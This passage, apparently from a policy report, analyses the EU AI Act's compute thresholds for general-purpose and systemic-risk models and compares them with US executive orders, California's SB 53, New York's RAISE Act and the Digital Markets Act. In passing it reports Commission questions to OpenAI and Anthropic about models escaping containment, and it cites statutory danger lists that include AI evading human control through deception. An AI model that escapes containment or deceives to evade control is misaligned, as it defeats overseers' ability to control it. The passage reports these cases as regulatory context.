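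The change may have had a legal reason. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP is in the Act itself, whereas the 10^23 figure appears only in guidelines, which cannot shift the burden of proof in court. The Commission still uses the old term in one passage, on companies that modify models, where it describes 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for a model "being presumed" to be general-purpose. This is probably left over from the draft.

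The change for models trained only on code is smaller than it appears. The AI Office already treated code as a kind of text in April. The July footnote repeats this, which settles that a code model meets the condition about outputs but not whether coding is narrow. But because the Commission dropped the April example, the provider of a model that only completes lines of Python has to argue without official support that coding is narrow.

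The Commission also dropped the April draft's example of a speech model, the only one in which benchmarks brought a model into scope. Providers therefore have no example of the evidence that would show a model is general when it doesn't meet the criterion.

### What exists at 10^25 FLOP but not at 10^23

The Act has a detailed procedure for disputes about the systemic-risk threshold but no equivalent for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

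| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 51(2) of the Act | Non-binding Guidelines |
| Notification | Within two weeks | None |
| Contesting the result | Arguments submitted with the notification | No procedure |
| Who must produce evidence | The provider | Not specified |
| Models the threshold misses | The Commission can designate them under Annex XIII | No designation procedure |

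The two weeks run from when the model passes 10^25 FLOP or when the provider learns that it will. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve computing capacity in advance. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rises.

A provider can argue when it notifies the Commission that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. It must supply evidence about the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data and training methods too. To rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call it into question, so raising a doubt is not enough. The provider can't rely on safeguards either, because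 the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

The provider has to comply with the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

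The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models under the criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

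At the 10^23 FLOP threshold, providers decide for themselves whether their models are general-purpose. The European Commission's list of documents to submit through its online platform includes systemic-risk notifications and requests for reassessment, but it has no entry for a provider who thinks its model is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

This informality lets a company with a large but narrow model, such as one for transcription, treat it as outside Chapter V without permission, whereas a company that contests systemic-risk status has to comply in the meantime. But the transcription company has no procedure for getting its view formally confirmed, and may learn that the Commission disagrees only when it receives a request for information.

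The lack of a designation procedure for general-purpose models is riskier for the provider of a small general model. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the systemic-risk duties begin once the Commission informs the provider. But a model that meets Article 3(63) is general-purpose from the day it reaches the market, even if its training compute is below 10^23 FLOP and nobody has noticed that it qualifies. Its provider could find out a year later that it has been breaking the law since the model's release.

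The Commission is most likely to learn of such a model from the companies that use it. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model file a reasoned complaint against its provider. A company that cannot get the documentation it needs for a small model has a motive to complain, and its product may be good evidence of what the model can do. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for these companies.

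Article 51(2) applies only to general-purpose models, so a narrow model should fall outside it even if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But Article 52 provides only for arguments about systemic risk, not for the argument that a model isn't general-purpose. A cautious provider would probably notify the Commission and make that argument anyway.

### A capable model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP

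Suppose a start-up sells a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 8.3 trillion tokens using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The model translates, summarises, drafts letters and writes simple programs reasonably well. Under the April draft, its training compute would have been five times the threshold, so the model would have been presumed general-purpose. The Commission has since raised the threshold, and the model's compute is now half the required amount.

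The start-up should first check its estimate. With the 30% margin the Commission allows, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, all below the threshold. But if the start-up trained the model by distillation, counting the compute the larger model used to produce its outputs could raise the total above 10^23.

If the total stays below the threshold, the criterion indicates that the model is not general-purpose. The start-up still has to consider the definition in Article 3(63), however. Under recital 98, the model "should be considered" general because it has a billion parameters and its 8.3 trillion training tokens are a large amount of data by most standards. A court would have to weigh the recital against the threshold that the Commission derived from it. A model with 900 million parameters would fall outside the recital but could still meet the definition.

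The start-up should then test the model on a varied set of tasks and keep the results. There is no official test, but the four abilities in the JRC framework are a reasonable starting point, along with any the start-up advertises to customers. If the model handles most of these tasks competently, the start-up should treat it as general-purpose. If it is competent at only one or two, the results are evidence that it falls outside Chapter V.

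A company that treats the model as general-purpose has to do the paperwork that Article 53 requires. This burden is modest compared with the maximum fine, which is €15 million for any company with a turnover of less than €500 million.

A fine for an honest mistake seems unlikely when the Commission's own criterion indicated that the model was not general-purpose. But under paragraph 20 the compute figure is not decisive, so having used less than 10^23 FLOP is not a complete defence. If the test results are ambiguous, the start-up should write down its reasoning and ask the AI Office, which the Commission has invited providers to contact proactively about compliance.

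The start-up would also have to repeat the calculation if it trained the model further, because the additional compute counts towards the same total. Another 8.4 trillion tokens would take this model past 10^23 FLOP.

A competitor with an identical model could check only the model's training compute and skip this work, and the AI Office would probably never contact them. The rules therefore put careful providers at a small disadvantage.

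### How the thresholds can change

The Commission can change the 10^23 figure by revising the Guidelines. It has said it will consider providers' experience, technological and market developments, its own enforcement actions and rulings by the Court of Justice. It could choose another number, add benchmarks or abandon compute, as long as the result is compatible with Article 3(63).

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure only by adopting a delegated act, which amends certain details of a law under powers granted by that law. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting to it. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts when they are necessary to keep the systemic-risk thresholds in line with the state of the art. It can also use them to add benchmarks and other indicators.

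Article 51(3) does not cover the definition of a general-purpose model, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to put 10^23 FLOP or any other number into Article 3(63).

The Court of Justice can settle what the definition means, but only once a case reaches it, for example when a provider challenges a fine or a national court asks for an interpretation in a dispute between companies. The Court would interpret phrases such as "a wide range of distinct tasks" and would not need to choose a compute figure. If it held that a model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP was general-purpose, the ruling would not itself change the Guidelines, but it would give the Commission good reason to revise them.

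### What had changed by December 2026

The 10^23 criterion appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But it gives the same compute figure as the 2025 text, and the Commission's publication page is dated 18 July 2025, so the 2026 dates are probably mistakes. The AI Office has also released answers to frequently asked questions about the definitions and compute thresholds, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, but these explain the rules without revising them.

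The systemic-risk threshold has received much more attention. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification.

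An internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, even though dozens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

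This is slower than the JRC's outside experts advised. Erben and colleagues recommended a review every six months, and on that schedule the Commission would have completed two between July 2025 and December 2026.

The AI Office has begun enforcement by sending questions to providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, concludes from the requests of 24 August that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for both general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

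The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, contributed some of the questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This account, dated 25 November, mentions no model designated under Annex XIII and no dispute about whether a model is general-purpose.

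Outside pressure also focuses on the most advanced models. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, including their compute. Such checks would help at the 10^23 FLOP threshold only if the AI Office also applied them to companies that have declared nothing.

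The Commission has invited the scientific panel and others to contribute to future reviews of the Guidelines. Uuk notes that the panel's vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. In 2022, Moës proposed identifying general-purpose AI with a testing suite, or with an official list of tasks until such a suite existed.

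## How other laws combine a number with a description

Lawmakers elsewhere have also faced the choice between a description that fits their purpose and a number that is easy to check. Most used both, but they differed greatly in how much legal weight they gave the number.

### A list of dangers and an interim number

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined such a model as one that was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be used in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, enabling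 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

The list could be this short because matching one item is enough and the drafters only had to name what they feared. The AI Act can list high-risk uses for the same reasons. A list for judging generality has to cover much more, because matching one item would not show that a model is general.

But companies could not tell from the list whether a model had these abilities. The order did not specify how good a model had to be at finding software flaws, or how much work a modification could take and still count as easy. Experts have to test a finished model to answer such questions, but the government also wanted reports on training that companies were still planning.

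The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

On a plain reading, these numbers alone decided which models companies had to report in the meantime, and they did not match the description well. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than 2% of the compute that triggered reporting, but it could have had all three dangerous abilities. A model trained only on DNA is hard to describe as trained on "broad data", but its developer had to report it above 10^23 FLOP.

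That second figure is the same as the Commission's, but the order used it for narrow models, presumably because they could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The Commission's condition about outputs excludes most such models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, which relies on testing instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order calls for classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Testing for one kind of ability is much easier than testing for generality. Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't check their own models in advance. This matters little while the review is voluntary, but it would be a serious defect if the test determined who could be fined.

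### California's three tests

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, starts with a description. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This is almost the definition that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and lost in the negotiations. The law then adds a compute threshold and a revenue threshold:

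| Term | Test | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The description above | Keeps out narrow models, however large |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Its developer must publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments |

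California leaves "generality" and "tasks" as vague as the EU does, but this causes much less trouble. Close cases are rare because the compute threshold excludes the small models that might cause them, and few companies that spend tens of millions of dollars training a model could argue that it does only one thing. SB 53 is therefore poor evidence that a description would work without a number.

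SB 53 also has a list of dangers, similar to the one in the executive order. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The list determines what a large developer has to assess once the law covers it, but it is not part of the definition of a frontier model, so nobody has to test a model for dangerous abilities to find out whether the law applies.

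The law has no procedure for a developer to argue that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is harmless, and the state has no power to designate a model below that threshold. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that this might require another law. The current law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

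From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex the check is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two criteria resemble the Commission's reasons for choosing compute. The Guidelines, however, have no fixed schedule for review.

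### What New York took out

New York's RAISE Act originally relied more heavily on numbers. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version signed in December 2025, which defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

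This second clause addressed the problem distillation poses for any compute threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered some models trained with about a fourteenth of the main threshold's compute. It depended on where a model's abilities came from as well as how much compute its own training took, and the EU's 10^23 criterion has no equivalent rule.

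Legislators later removed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the Act on condition that they amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model, and replaces the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test.

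New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

New York exempts universities by name and smaller companies by revenue, so its compute threshold doesn't need to exclude them. The Commission, by contrast, raised its threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP partly because academic and non-profit groups had trained some of the smaller models in its sample. It could not have added similar exemptions in its Guidelines, because Article 3(63) makes no exception for small or academic providers that place a model on the market.

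### Gatekeepers and the right to disagree

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) provides the best evidence of what happens when companies contest a numerical threshold. It imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind very large online platforms. A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, provides an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position. These conditions are about as vague as "significant generality", so the DMA attaches figures to them.

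The user thresholds are 45 million end users and 10,000 business users (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The company must also have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion (Wolters Kluwer, *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*). The law presumes that a company that meets these thresholds is a gatekeeper. When the company notifies the Commission, it can argue that, "exceptionally", it does not fit the description. The Commission can accept the arguments, reject them or open an investigation.

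Apple avoided designation for its messaging service iMessage, even though the service met the thresholds. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and decided the following February not to designate it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services*. Microsoft won the same result for its search engine Bing, its browser Edge and its advertising service, which also met the thresholds.

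ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had passed the threshold for market value but not the one for turnover. It argued unsuccessfully that its value came mainly from its business in China, and that TikTok did not lock users in because they also used rival platforms. At a hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyer said 70–80% of users did so, according to *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026).

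The EU's General Court had already rejected these arguments in its *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). According to Wolters Kluwer, the court held that the Commission was wrong to treat ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, but that ByteDance had not shown that it could not use its wealth from elsewhere to strengthen its position in Europe. The court required arguments that call the presumption into question with "a high degree of plausibility", and it refused to consider evidence that ByteDance had not first given to the Commission.

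ByteDance appealed. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, whose opinion advises the Court of Justice but does not bind it, proposed dismissing the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi would require "genuinely compelling" arguments but would oblige the Commission to investigate if a company presents them.

These cases suggest that a company gains little by complaining that a threshold is crude. It needs specific evidence, early on, that its own product lacks the quality the threshold is meant to indicate. According to Wolters Kluwer, every service that reached this kind of investigation escaped designation. Only a handful reached it, however, and the Commission had already rejected the weaker cases.

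The AI Act borrows the DMA's wording for its 10^25 threshold, so providers who contest systemic-risk status will probably face a similarly high standard. At 10^23 there is no presumption to rebut, but the Guidelines use the word "exceptionally", which the General Court took as one sign that the DMA's standard of proof is high. Biondi called the court's use of that word "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees, the Commission will find it harder to argue that a narrow model must also be an unusual case.

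A company can also argue that the threshold does not apply to its product. Meta did this with Facebook Marketplace, which the Commission had classed as a service through which businesses sell to consumers. Meta had limited the number of listings per user shortly before the decision, but the Commission relied on data from the previous three years. The General Court annulled the designation in June 2026 because the Commission had not considered the change or adequately explained its conclusion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026). In the same case, Meta failed to overturn the designation of Messenger. The Marketplace ruling changed little in practice because the Commission had withdrawn that designation a year earlier, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

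Marketplace is probably the closest parallel to a dispute about whether a model is general-purpose, because both concern a product's category, not its size. If the Commission pursued the provider of a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it would likewise have to explain why the model fits the category, because the compute figure alone would not establish that.

### Which prevails, the number or the description?

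The rules fall along a scale, from numbers that decide the matter to numbers that only point towards an answer:

| Rule | Number | Effect of the number | Role of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Decided who reported until officials set other conditions | Named the models of concern |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Decides which foundation models and developers the law covers | Excludes narrow models |
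| Digital Markets Act | Users, plus turnover or market value | Creates a presumption | Lets a company rebut the presumption |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | Creates a presumption | Lets a provider rebut the presumption |
| The Guidelines | 10^23 | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | Overrides the number in both directions |

The Commission's 10^23 criterion has the least legal force of the five. Unlike the American thresholds, it can also misclassify models, because Article 3(63) defines "general-purpose" separately from the compute figure. California and New York define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the number can't misclassify one, although legislators may decide that it covers the wrong models.

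Most other AI laws with a compute threshold use it to find the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that also made training compute one of the criteria for identifying "critical AI". California and New York define general models in words alone. These laws support the Commission's view that compute is a convenient trigger for legal duties, but they set no precedent for using it to decide whether a model is general.

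The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a better precedent, because its figures are also proxies for qualities that the law describes in words. But its user threshold is more closely tied to the quality it represents, since a platform with 45 million users reaches many people, which is much of what makes it a gateway. Training compute measures what went into a model, and a developer can use 10^23 FLOP to train a model that only plays chess.
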